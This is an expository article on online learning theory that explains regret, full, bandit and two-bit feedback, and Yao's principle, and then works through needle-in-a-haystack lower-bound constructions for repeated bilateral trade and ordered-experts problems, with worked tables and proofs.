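# Needle-in-a-haystack lower bounds for learning an unknown best action under limited feedback

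## The learning game, its feedback and regret

Online learning is the study of learners that make a sequence of decisions and find out along the way how well they are working, such as a seller trying out prices or a retailer deciding how much stock to hold. The theory includes algorithms with guarantees and lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can bring its losses below a certain level. Needle-in-a-haystack lower bounds are an extreme kind. One action is much better than all the others, but the learner does not know which, and trying the others gives it almost no hint, so it keeps losing at the same rate however long it plays. Other constructions use two options of nearly equal quality, or many options of which one is slightly better. Their lower bounds grow more slowly, and good algorithms can meet them.

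Much recent work on such bounds concerns repeated bilateral trade, in which a broker sets a price for each seller-buyer pair in a sequence. *Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) began the study of regret in this problem, and its definition of a game also covers most related problems.

### The game and the regret

A game has a set of actions $X$, a set of possible outcomes $Y$, a reward function $\rho(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1, and a feedback function $\varphi(x,y)$. It also has a class of environments, each of which is a way of producing a sequence of outcomes. Play lasts for $T$ rounds, and $T$ is the horizon. Round $t$ goes like this:

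1. The environment produces an outcome $y_t$, which the learner cannot see.
2. The learner picks an action $x_t$, using the feedback from earlier rounds and, if it likes, some random draws of its own.
3. The learner earns $\rho(x_t,y_t)$.
4. The learner sees $\varphi(x_t,y_t)$ and nothing else.

Reward and feedback are separate functions, so a learner can earn something without finding out how much.

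The regret of a learner is the expected total reward of the best fixed action minus the expected total reward of the learner:

$$R_T=\max_{x\in X}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho(x,y_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The expectations average over the learner's random draws and any randomness in the environment. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of a player who knows the environment in advance but must use one action throughout. Total reward alone would be a poor measure of the learner, because in some environments rewards are low for every player.

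Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $T$. A learner that ignored all feedback and always chose an action 0.1 worse than the best would have linear regret, $0.1\,T$, so its average regret per round would never shrink. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, calls average regret that stays above a constant "an epic fail". If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shrinks toward zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ comes to 10 over a hundred rounds, or 0.1 a round, and to 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. In the long run such a learner earns as much per round as if it had known the best action from the start, and in this sense it has learned.

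Sublinear regret is easy to achieve in some games even when the outcomes follow no pattern. Orabona (2019) opens *Online Learning* with a game in which, each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, incurs the squared error as a loss and then sees the number. (Using losses instead of rewards only reverses the signs.) A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most $4+4\ln T$ on every sequence, even if the adversary chooses each number after seeing the guess. Over a million rounds that is about 59. Linear regret therefore comes from particular combinations of rewards and feedback, not from unpredictability alone.

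Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. John Milnor seems to have suggested the name, which Savage disliked as too "charged with emotion". In 1957, James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games, with a randomized strategy whose average regret tends to zero.

### What the learner sees, and who chooses the outcomes

With full feedback, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, while with bandit feedback it sees only the reward of the action it played. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book gives the example of a learner that must assign each item one of ten labels. Under full feedback it is then shown the correct label. Under bandit feedback it is told only whether its guess was right, so a wrong guess still leaves nine candidates.

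How much limited feedback increases regret depends on the game. Zuo (2026), in *Online Learning with Ordered Experts (via Two-point Feedback)*, compared types of feedback while keeping the game's losses the same. In each round, the learner follows one of $N$ experts, each of whom recommends a point on a line, such as a price or a stock level. The loss can rise and fall only by a limited total amount along the line. With full feedback, the smallest regret any learner can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. With one observation per round, it is of order $\sqrt{NT}$ for $N$ up to $T$. A learner that plays two recommendations per round, incurs the average of their losses and observes both can achieve regret of about $\sqrt{T}+N$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

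In a stochastic environment, the outcomes are independent and identically distributed (iid) draws from a distribution that the learner does not know, so past rounds are evidence about future ones. An oblivious adversary instead fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before play, knowing the learner's algorithm but not its random draws.

An iid environment is equivalent to choosing a fixed outcome sequence at random. The best action for each sequence does at least as well on it as the action that is best on average, so the learner's regret on some fixed sequence is at least its regret in the iid environment. A lower bound proved with iid outcomes therefore also holds against an oblivious adversary. Conversely, an upper bound on an algorithm's regret against every oblivious adversary also holds in iid environments.

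A learner can guarantee sublinear regret only if the adversary does not know its random draws in advance. Suppose there are two actions and the learner is deterministic. The adversary can work out every choice in advance and put reward 0 on the chosen action and 1 on the other. After $T$ rounds the learner's total reward is 0. The total rewards of the two actions sum to $T$, so one of them has at least $T/2$, and the regret is at least $T/2$ even with full feedback. If the learner randomizes, standard algorithms for a finite set of actions have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. A lower bound for deterministic learners alone would not apply to these algorithms, so proofs have to cover randomized learners.

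### Bilateral trade

In bilateral trade a new seller and a new buyer arrive on each round. The seller's value $s$ is the lowest price she would accept, the buyer's value $b$ is the highest price he would pay, and both lie between 0 and 1. The broker, who is the learner, posts a single price $p$ to both. They trade if $s\le p\le b$, and the reward is the gain from trade:

$$\rho\big(p,(s,b)\big)=\begin{cases} b-s & \text{if } s\le p\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

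The price affects the reward only by deciding whether the trade happens. If it does, the seller gains $p-s$ and the buyer gains $b-p$, which add up to $b-s$ at any price. Some versions instead use social welfare as the reward, which is the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. This adds $s$ to the reward in every round whatever the broker does, so the regret is the same.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some cases no trading mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest, leaving neither worse off, and running without a subsidy. A posted price can miss worthwhile trades but has the other three properties. The broker must find a good price without knowing the valuations.

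After each round, a broker with full feedback sees both valuations, $s$ and $b$. With two-bit feedback, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call realistic feedback, it sees only whether the seller accepted and whether the buyer accepted. With one-bit feedback, it sees only whether a trade took place. Jin (2026), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*, studies an intermediate case in which the broker sees one side's valuation and only whether the other side accepted, as when a shop knows its own costs but sees only whether a customer buys.

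Suppose the seller's value $s$ is 0.2, the buyer's value $b$ is 0.7 and the broker posts 0.5. Both accept and the reward is 0.5. A broker with full feedback would know that any price from 0.2 to 0.7 would have earned the same and any other price nothing. A broker with two-bit feedback knows only that $s$ is at most 0.5 and $b$ is at least 0.5. The table compares this pair with five others the broker might have met at the same price.

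| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller accepts 0.5 | Buyer accepts 0.5 | Reward at 0.5 | Reward at 0.3 | Reward at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | yes | no | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.5, the pairs $(s,b)=(0.2,0.7)$ and $(0.45,0.55)$ both give two acceptances, so the broker cannot tell whether it earned 0.5 or 0.1, or whether a price of 0.3 would have earned 0.5 or nothing. If the seller refuses and the buyer accepts, the broker knows it earned zero but not whether a higher price would have helped. For example, a price of 0.65 earns 0.3 from the pair $(0.6,0.9)$ and nothing from $(0.8,0.7)$. The broker knows what every price would have earned only if both refuse, because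 then $s>0.5>b$ and no price could have produced a trade.

One-bit feedback gives the broker even less information. All four failed trades in the table look the same, so the broker cannot tell whether to try a higher price or a lower one. In *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade*, Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026) treat this ambiguity as the main difficulty of the one-bit case.

Azar, Fiat and Fusco (2022), in *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade*, describe both kinds of feedback as strictly harder than bandit feedback. For two-bit feedback, the claim holds when regret is compared. *Repeated Bilateral Trade Against a Smoothed Adversary* (2023) proves that, against an adversary whose valuations cannot be too concentrated, two-bit feedback forces regret of order $T^{3/4}$, where bandit feedback would allow $T^{2/3}$. The claim is less obvious for a single round, because after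 a failed trade the broker knows who refused, while a bandit learner would see only a zero.

The table also works as a six-round game. A broker who always posts 0.5 earns 0.6. The best fixed prices, 0.3 and 0.65, each earn 0.8, so the regret of always posting 0.5 is 0.2. A broker who knew all six pairs and could change the price for each would earn 1.2. Cosson and colleagues measure their algorithms against that stronger standard, but they assume that the valuations are fixed linear functions of features the broker sees before posting a price. Without such structure, the broker may learn nothing about the next pair from earlier rounds, and the usual standard is the best fixed price.

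### Minimax regret and Yao's principle

The worst-case regret of a learner is its regret in whichever environment of the class is worst for it. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve:

$$R_T^\star=\inf_{\text{learners}}\ \sup_{\text{environments}} R_T.$$

To prove that $R_T^\star$ is at least $r$, one has to show that every learner has regret at least $r$ in some environment in the class. This environment has to depend on the learner, because a learner that always plays the best action for a given environment has no regret there. Lower-bound proofs therefore use a family of environments.

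We can't analyze every learner separately, so we use Yao's principle, from a 1977 paper by Andrew Yao. Before play starts, we draw one environment from a probability distribution that we choose over the family. If every deterministic learner has regret of at least $r$ on average over this draw, then every randomized learner has regret of at least $r$ in at least one environment of the family.

The proof is short. A randomized learner is a deterministic learner chosen at random, since once its random draws are settled its behaviour is too. Write $a$ for a deterministic learner, $P$ for an environment and $R(a,P)$ for the regret of $a$ in $P$. Then

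$$\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_a R(a,P)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\,\mathbb{E}_a R(a,P)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_a\,\mathbb{E}_P R(a,P)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \mathbb{E}_P R(a,P).$$

The inequality holds because a maximum is at least an average, the two averages can be swapped, and an average is at least a minimum. *No-Regret M♮-Concave Function Maximization* (2024) gives the same inequality for regret, with sequences of reward functions in place of environments.

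The benchmark inside $R(a,P)$ is the best action for the environment actually drawn, so it changes with the draw, which the learner doesn't know. The learner may know the distribution, but, as Azar and colleagues stress, the random environment must not depend on the learner. *Lower Bounds for Randomized Linear-Oracle Optimization over Strongly Convex Sets* (2026) proves that, at least for a finite family and bounded losses, the hardest distribution gives exactly the minimax value, so the method can in principle give a tight bound.

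A one-round trading game illustrates Yao's principle. The valuations are (0, 0.4) or (0.6, 1) with equal probability, and in either case a price between the two valuations earns 0.4. No price lies in both intervals, so a deterministic broker trades in at most one of the two cases and has average regret of at least 0.2. Therefore every randomized broker has regret of at least 0.2 in at least one case. A broker who posts 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability has regret of exactly 0.2 in both, so the minimax regret for this pair of environments is 0.2.

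If the same coin flip fixes the valuations for all $T$ rounds, the minimax regret is still 0.2, because the broker can learn the result of the flip in the first round, even under two-bit feedback. At a price of 0.2, the seller accepts in one case and refuses in the other. For regret to grow with $T$, the draw has to stay hidden from the learner for many rounds, or the outcomes have to keep changing in ways that no learner can anticipate. Proofs that hide the draw often rely on the KL divergence, a measure of how easily samples reveal which of two distributions produced them.

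### Matching bounds

To prove an upper bound on minimax regret, we give an algorithm and show that its regret is at most some constant times $f(T)$ in every environment of the class. To prove a lower bound, we give a hard family of environments and show that every learner has regret of at least some other constant times $f(T)$ in at least one of them. If $f$ is the same in both, the bounds match, and we write $R_T^\star=\Theta(f(T))$. Authors often also call bounds matching when they differ by logarithmic factors. For example, the algorithm that Jin describes as matching a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ has a guarantee that is larger by a factor of some power of $\log T$.

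Matching upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $T$, but their constants can be very far apart. For bilateral trade with iid valuations and full feedback, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove matching bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$, with a constant of about 0.05 in the lower bound and over a million in the upper bound. Since regret cannot exceed $T$, the upper bound is uninformative until $T$ passes about a trillion, though they note that a conjectured sharper inequality would bring its constant below 11. Any algorithm matches a linear lower bound, because its regret is at most $T$.

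## One good action hidden among many

Suppose a learner has $M$ actions. One of them, the needle, has loss 0 in every round, and each of the others has loss 1/2, with no noise. The learner knows all of this except which action is the needle.

With full feedback, the learner would see all $M$ losses after the first round and play the needle from then on, so its regret would be at most 1/2. With bandit feedback, a loss of 1/2 rules out the action the learner played but gives no information about which remaining action is the needle, because all wrong actions have the same loss.

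### Counting the misses

To lower-bound the regret of every learner, we place the needle uniformly at random among the $M$ actions. By Yao's principle, we then only need to consider deterministic learners. A deterministic learner's choices depend only on past feedback, which is always 1/2 until it finds the needle, so the sequence of actions it tries before then is fixed in advance. After $s$ rounds it has tried at most $s$ different actions from this sequence, and the needle is equally likely to be any of the $M$ actions, so the learner has found it with probability at most $s/M$.

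In any round $s$ that ends with the needle still unfound, the learner has lost 1/2. The needle itself never loses anything, so the learner's regret is its total loss:

$$R_T\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{s=1}^{\min(M,T)}\Big(1-\frac{s}{M}\Big)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{M-1}{4} & \text{if } M\le T,\\[2ex] \dfrac{T}{2}\Big(1-\dfrac{T+1}{2M}\Big) & \text{if } M\ge T.\end{cases}$$

A learner that tries a new action every round until it finds the needle, then stays with it, has exactly this regret, so the lower bound for this family cannot be improved. With four actions and at least four rounds, the needle is equally likely to be first, second, third or fourth in the learner's order, giving 0, 1, 2 or 3 misses. The average is 1.5 misses and the regret is 0.75, which matches the formula.

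If $M$ is at most $T$, the regret is about $M/4$ and does not grow with $T$. If $M$ is larger than $T$, the regret is at least $T/4$, and it approaches $T/2$ as $M$ grows, because the learner usually runs out of rounds before it finds the good action. The table gives the regret to the nearest whole number.

| Number of actions $M$ | Regret over 1,000 rounds | Regret over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
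| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 475 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 250,000 |

With a fixed number of actions, regret stops growing once the learner has had time to try them all, so it isn't linear in the horizon $T$. Linear regret requires the number of candidate actions $M$ to grow with $T$, and $M=T$ is enough. If the game has infinitely many actions, the environment can always hide the good one among $T$ candidates, because the definition of minimax regret fixes $T$ before taking the worst environment.

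The needle family is hard only because the learner has many actions to search. When $M$ is much smaller than $T$, bandit feedback is harder to learn from if rewards are noisy and the gaps between actions are small, which forces regret of order $\sqrt{MT}$. With 100 actions and a million rounds, that regret is of order 10,000, compared with 25 for the needle family.

How long the search takes depends on the kind of question the learner can ask. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find one action among 1,000 if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Here the learner finds out only whether the action it just tried is the good one, so it misses about 500 times on average before finding it.

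### Two probes per round

A learner that tries two actions at once should search about twice as fast. Zuo proves a lower bound for this case in the ordered-experts problem, where the learner's loss is the average of the two actions' losses, and losses may rise and fall along the line of actions by a total of at most 1. The needle family meets this limit exactly, because the loss drops from 1/2 to 0 at the needle and then rises back to 1/2.

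Let $M$ be the number of experts or the number of rounds, whichever is smaller, and let $\tau$ be the round in which the learner first plays the needle. After $s$ rounds the learner has touched at most $2s$ candidates, so it has found the needle with probability at most $2s/M$. Summing the chances that it is still searching gives an expected $\tau$ of at least $M/4$. Each round before $\tau$ costs 1/2, so the regret is at least

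$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{M}{4}-1\Big)=\tfrac{M}{8}-\tfrac12 .$$

For small $M$ this bound is negative. But the regret is also at least 1/4, because each action the learner plays in the first round is probably wrong and has an expected loss of at least 1/4. The larger of the two bounds is always at least $M/24$, and both equal $M/24$ at $M=6$. This proves Zuo's theorem that every two-probe learner has regret of at least $M/24$ for some position of the needle.

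The theorem's constant is loose. If the number of candidates $M$ is even, a learner that works through them in pairs and has time to finish has regret of exactly $M/8$, about half the regret with one probe. With 100 candidates, the regret is 12.5 with two probes and 24.75 with one, while the theorem's lower bound is only about 4.2.

Zuo needs only the order of growth, and the needle family shows that no algorithm can avoid the $N$ in his upper bound of about $\sqrt T+N$. With a million rounds and 100,000 experts, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, but every algorithm has regret of more than 4,000 for some needle position.

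The same losses become easy to learn with slightly richer feedback. Zuo also studies a version in which each loss is the sum of a part that never falls along the line and a part that never rises, and the learner sees the two parts separately. In the needle family, an action above the needle loses 1/2 through the rising part, and an action below it loses 1/2 through the falling part. After each miss, the learner therefore knows which way to go and can use binary search. With 1,000 actions and one probe per round, it misses at most nine times and has regret of at most 4.5, instead of about 250. Zuo's two-probe algorithm for this version has regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, without the extra $N$.

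So a needle among finitely many ordered actions is a serious obstacle only if the learner can't tell from a miss which direction the needle is in. Two-bit feedback in bilateral trade does reveal the direction, but a needle family exists in that setting too.

### A price that has to be exact

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues build each instance in the family from a number $x$ close to 1/2. In each round, the seller's value $S$ is 0 or $x$, each with probability 1/2, and the buyer's value $B$ is $x$ or 1, each with probability 1/2. The values are independent of each other and across rounds, so each of the four possible pairs $(S, B)$ has probability 1/4. The broker may know all of this except $x$.

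| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Gain at a price below $x$ | Gain at the price $x$ | Gain at a price above $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x$ | $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Average | | $(1+x)/4$ | $1/2$ | $(2-x)/4$ |

The price $x$ earns 1/2 on average, and when $x$ is near 1/2 every other price earns about 3/8. The difference comes from the pairs $(0,x)$ and $(x,1)$. A price below $x$ loses the trade with the seller who will accept no less than $x$, and a price above $x$ loses the trade with the buyer who will pay no more than $x$. The intervals $[0,x]$ and $[x,1]$ are both long, but they share only the point $x$.

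Compared with posting $x$, a broker loses $(1-x)/4$ per round on average if its price is too low, and $x/4$ if its price is too high. Both losses are about 1/8 when $x$ is close to 1/2, so a broker who never posts exactly $x$ has regret of about $T/8$. Over 1,000 rounds, the best fixed price earns 500 on average and this broker earns about 375. Since $x$ can be as close to 1/2 as we like, the minimax regret is at least $T/8$, provided that there is always some such $x$ that the broker never posts.

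### Why binary search does not help

After a miss, the broker can often tell whether $x$ is higher or lower. At a price below $x$, the buyer always accepts and the seller refuses half the time, so a refusal by the seller means that $x$ is higher. At a price above $x$, the seller always accepts and the buyer refuses half the time, so a refusal by the buyer means that $x$ is lower. At $x$ itself, both always accept.

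Suppose first that $x$ is one of $M$ prices on a grid that the broker knows. It can post the middle price and keep posting it until somebody refuses, then move to the middle of the half that remains, and so on. If a price happens to be $x$, no refusal comes and the broker stays there, which is what it wants. Each wrong price lasts two rounds on average, and the broker tries at most $\log_2 M$ wrong prices, so its regret is at most about

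$$2\cdot\log_2 M\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac14\log_2 M .$$

For a grid of a million prices this is about 5, no matter how many rounds follow.

For this to be a constant fraction of $T$, the number of grid points must be exponential in $T$. For example, regret of $T/16$ over 1,000 rounds requires at least $2^{250}$ prices, or more than $10^{75}$. In the first example, 1,000 actions were enough for regret of about $T/4$.

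A grid of exponentially many prices also suffices for a linear lower bound. In this family the seller and the buyer never both refuse, so only three kinds of feedback can occur. A deterministic broker therefore has at most $3^{t-1}$ possible prices in round $t$, one for each history of feedback, and fewer than $3^T/2$ over all $T$ rounds. If $x$ is drawn at random from a grid of $3^T$ prices near 1/2, then with probability at least 1/2 it is not among the prices the broker could ever post. The regret is then at least about $T/16$.

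With one-bit feedback, a much smaller grid is enough. A trade happens half the time at every price above or below $x$, so a failed trade rules out only that price, and the broker must again eliminate candidates one at a time. With a million rounds and a grid of a million prices near 1/2, its regret is at least about 62,500, whereas a broker with two-bit feedback can keep its regret to about 5.

But prices in bilateral trade can be any number between 0 and 1, and the two-bit broker fails there as well. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this directly for randomized brokers. A fixed strategy gives a probability distribution over prices for each round and each possible history of feedback. Under each distribution, at most $n$ prices can have probability $1/n$ or more, for every $n$, so we can arrange all prices with positive probability in a possibly infinite list. There are at most $4^{t-1}$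 histories before round $t$, so we can merge the lists for all histories and all rounds into one. No list contains every number in an interval, so some $x$ close to 1/2 is missing from it.

The broker has probability zero of posting this $x$ in any round. The feedback depends on $x$, since refusals steer the broker toward it, but the list covers every history that could arise. The broker's expected loss is therefore about 1/8 per round, which gives the bound of $T/8$.

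Because the list covers all rounds, the same $x$ forces the broker to suffer linear regret at every horizon. This can't happen with a fixed finite set of actions, because a learner that tries them all will eventually find the good one. In that case, the regret stays linear only if the number of actions grows with $T$.

After 100 rounds, a broker that searches by halving has halved the interval about 50 times and knows $x$ to within $10^{-15}$. Its earnings have not improved, because a price that is off by $10^{-15}$ loses the same trades as a price that is off by 0.1. If the broker could see the two valuations after each round, it would see $x$ itself in three rounds out of four, and its total regret would be about 1/6.

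The theorem applies to the continuous model, where it rules out a guarantee that holds for all independent valuations, however concentrated they are. Real prices come in whole cents, and if the broker and the benchmark must both use a grid of $M$ prices, this family forces regret of at most about $\tfrac14\log_2 M$, which for any real currency is a handful of trades. The construction also does not work if the valuations have bounded densities, because then no exact value has positive probability.

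The theorem holds even when the two valuations are independent, which is otherwise the most favourable assumption about them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, call independent values arguably the most canonical model of bilateral trade. They also note that the lower bound, originally stated for a single price, extends to brokers who post two, as long as the seller's price is never above the buyer's. As the table shows, the pair $(0,x)$ trades only if the buyer's price is at most $x$, and $(x,1)$ trades only if the seller's price is at least $x$. For both pairs to trade under this restriction, both prices must equal $x$. A broker allowed to subsidize trades could offer the seller slightly more than $x$ and charge the buyer slightly less, so it would need to know $x$ only approximately.

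### When a wide interval pays

Binary search works well if the seller's value $s$ and the buyer's value $b$ are unknown but the same in every round, with $s<b$. The broker posts 1/2, then the middle of whichever half must contain both values, and so on until a trade takes place. If the first $n$ prices fail, then both values lie in an interval of length $2^{-n}$. Each failure therefore adds less than $2^{-n}$ to the regret, so the total is less than $n\,2^{-n}$, which is never more than 1/2.

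Cosson and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. With $d$ observed features, their algorithm for two-bit feedback has regret of order $d\log d$, independent of $T$, even when compared with the best price in every round.

In the fixed-valuation game, the good prices form an interval whose length equals the gain from a trade, so an interval that is hard to find is worth little. This doesn't hold in the needle family, where the valuations vary from round to round. Each pair of valuations leaves a wide interval of profitable prices, but the best price must lie in two such intervals, which overlap at only a single point.

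### Hiding more than a factor of two

In the needle family, a broker who always posts 1/2 earns about three quarters of what the best price earns. A weaker goal is to earn only a constant fraction of the optimum. For $\alpha\ge 1$, a learner's $\alpha$-regret is the expected total reward of the best fixed action minus $\alpha$ times the learner's expected total reward. A learner with sublinear 2-regret earns, in the long run, at least half as much per round as the best fixed price.

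The needle can be a little sharper if the two valuations need not be independent. If they are $(0,x)$ or $(x,1)$ with equal probability, the price $x$ earns 1/2 and all other prices earn about 1/4. A lemma from Azar and colleagues implies that this factor of two is the largest possible advantage for a single hidden price. Suppose a price $p$ lies between two neighbouring points on a fine grid of prices. Whenever $p$ produces a trade, the interval from $s$ to $b$ either contains one of the two neighbours, which would have earned the same gain, or lies strictly between them, in which case the gain is tiny. So $p$ earns at most the sum of what its two neighbours earn, plus a small error, and the better neighbour earns at least about half as much as $p$.

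Nevertheless, Azar and colleagues prove that a broker who posts a single price and has two-bit feedback cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. They hide the quality of a whole interval of prices. The broker can easily post prices inside the interval but cannot find out that they are better than others.

The construction divides the prices from 0 to 1 into sections of length $\Delta$ and each section into cells of length $\delta$. The adversary picks one special section at random before play. In every other section, each cell gives one pair of valuations, with the seller's value at its lower end and the buyer's at its upper end. The special section instead gives one long pair, with the seller's value at the bottom of the section and the buyer's at the top. It also gives a pair at each border between two of its cells, where the seller and the buyer both value the good at exactly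 that price, so a trade between them gains nothing. There are $1/\delta$ pairs in all, and in each round the adversary draws one uniformly at random.

For $\alpha=2$, the construction uses $\Delta=1/4$ and $\delta=1/32$, which gives four sections of eight cells each. The special section contains one pair with a gain of 1/4 and seven pairs with no gain. The other three sections contain 24 pairs in total, each with a gain of 1/32. If the special section runs from 1/4 to 1/2, the long pair trades at a price of 0.3 and a short pair trades at a price of 0.6.

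A broker who posts 0.3 or 0.6 sees both sides accept in one round out of 32, whichever section is special, and the other frequencies don't depend on the special section either. Moving the special section changes only which seller meets which buyer. The sellers' values, taken together, are always $0, 1/32, \dots, 31/32$, and the buyers' are always $1/32, \dots, 1$, so how often each side accepts a single posted price stays the same. Because the seller's value never exceeds the buyer's, those two frequencies determine how often both accept, so no number of rounds reveals anything about the special section.

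The construction therefore depends on correlation between the seller's and buyer's values. If the values were independent, their separate distributions would determine the expected gain at every price, so two environments with the same two distributions would have the same best price.

The best price lies in the special section and earns $\Delta$ with probability $\delta$, or 1/128 per round in the example. The broker's price falls in the special section with probability $\Delta$, because the feedback never improves on a blind guess. Its expected gain per round is

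$$\delta\big(\Delta\cdot\Delta+(1-\Delta)\cdot\delta\big)\ \le\ \delta\,(\Delta^2+\delta).$$

In the example, the broker earns exactly 11/4096, just over a third of the 32/4096 that the best price earns. The 2-regret per round is $(32-22)/4096$, or about 0.0024.

For general $\alpha$, the proof takes $\Delta=1/(2\alpha)$ and $\delta=1/(8\alpha^2)$. The $\alpha$-regret is then at least

$$\big(\Delta-\alpha(\Delta^2+\delta)\big)\,\delta\,T=\frac{T}{64\,\alpha^3}.$$

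The argument does not yet cover a price exactly on the border between two cells. Such a price lies in two intervals at once, so a broker who knew the borders could earn up to twice as much there. Azar and colleagues therefore hide the borders in the same way as the needle $x$. They halve all valuations and add a random shift between 0 and 1/2, the same in every round, so the broker posts a border price with probability zero. Halving the valuations also halves the bound. For every constant $\alpha>1$ and every horizon $T$, the minimax $\alpha$-regret with a single price and two-bit feedback is therefore at least $T/(128\,\alpha^3)$.

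The bound shrinks quickly as $\alpha$ grows, mostly because the best price in the shifted construction earns only $1/(32\alpha^3)$ per round. The $\alpha$-regret is always at least a quarter of the optimum. The argument also requires the broker to post the same price to the seller and the buyer. If the broker could post a low price to the seller and a price more than $\delta$ higher to the buyer, only the long pair could accept both, and a trade would reveal that pair's location.

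## Two environments that produce the same feedback

Azar and colleagues could hide their special section because the feedback has the same distribution wherever the section lies. They needed several sections to show that no learner can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum. Two environments are enough to prove a lower bound on ordinary regret, and a longer horizon does not help the learner.

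The smallest example is a game that Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, calls "matching pennies in the dark". In each of $T$ rounds, the learner and the environment each pick 1 or 2. The learner loses 1 if the picks match and 0 otherwise, and it never sees any feedback. Suppose the environment picks either 1 in every round or 2 in every round. The learner can't tell which, so the expected number of rounds $N$ in which it picks 1 is the same in both cases. Its expected regret is $N$ if the environment always picks 1 and $T-N$ if it always picks 2. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is at least $T/2$. A learner that flips a fair coin every round has expected regret of exactly $T/2$ in both cases.

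### Why more rounds do not help

The argument also works for a learner that sees plenty of feedback, provided that the feedback on each action has the same distribution in both environments, $P$ and $Q$. Outcomes are iid in each environment. The learner has seen nothing before its first action, so that action has the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. The feedback on that action therefore does too, and so does the second action, and so on up to round $T$.

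Write $\Delta_P(x)$ for how much less action $x$ earns per round, on average, than the best action for $P$, and $\Delta_Q(x)$ for the same thing in $Q$. Suppose no action does well in both, so that $\Delta_P(x)+\Delta_Q(x)\ge\Delta$ for every $x$ and some $\Delta>0$. Then

$$R_T(P)+R_T(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Delta_P(x_t)+\Delta_Q(x_t)\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \Delta\,T,$$

and the regret is at least $\Delta T/2$ in one of the two environments.

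In terms of KL divergence, the divergence between a learner's full histories in two environments is a sum over rounds, where each round contributes the expected divergence between the two feedback distributions of the action played. Lattimore uses this identity to prove a general lower bound. In most hard instances each round can add a small positive amount, so a learner that plays enough rounds eventually tells the environments apart, and the bound depends on its loss before then. If the feedback distributions are identical, every term is zero and the learner can never tell the environments apart.

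### Rearranging who meets whom

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found such a pair for bilateral trade with one price and two-bit feedback. One environment draws the valuations from the density

$$f=\tfrac{64}{3}\Big(\mathbb{1}_{[0,\frac18]\times[\frac38,\frac48]}+\mathbb{1}_{[\frac28,\frac38]\times[\frac78,1]}+\mathbb{1}_{[\frac48,\frac58]\times[\frac58,\frac68]}\Big),$$

where the first interval in each product is for the seller and the second for the buyer. Each of the three squares has area 1/64 and so has probability 1/3. The other environment uses the mirror image $g(s,b)=f(1-b,1-s)$, which reflects all values around 1/2 and swaps the roles of seller and buyer.

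The sellers fall into three equally likely groups, and so do the buyers. These groups are the same under $f$ and $g$, and only the matching between them changes.

| Seller's value | Buyer's value under $f$ | Average gain under $f$ | Buyer's value under $g$ | Average gain under $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | 3/8 to 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 7/8 to 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 to 1/2 | 1/8 |
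| 1/2 to 5/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 | 3/8 |

The two lower groups of sellers and every buyer accept a price of 3/8, so it earns $(3/8+5/8)/3=1/3$ per round under $f$ and $(5/8+1/8)/3=1/4$ under $g$. Every seller and the two higher groups of buyers accept a price of 5/8, which earns 1/4 under $f$ and 1/3 under $g$. The best price is 3/8 under $f$ and 5/8 under $g$.

To see what the broker can learn at a price $p$, draw the unit square of valuations and cut it with a vertical and a horizontal line through the point $(p,p)$. The four rectangles correspond to the four possible kinds of feedback, so posting $p$ over and over tells the broker their probabilities and nothing else. Those probabilities agree under $f$ and $g$:

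| Price | Both accept | Only the seller accepts | Only the buyer accepts | Both refuse | Expected gain under $f$ | Expected gain under $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 7/16 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.276 | 0.234 |
| 5/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

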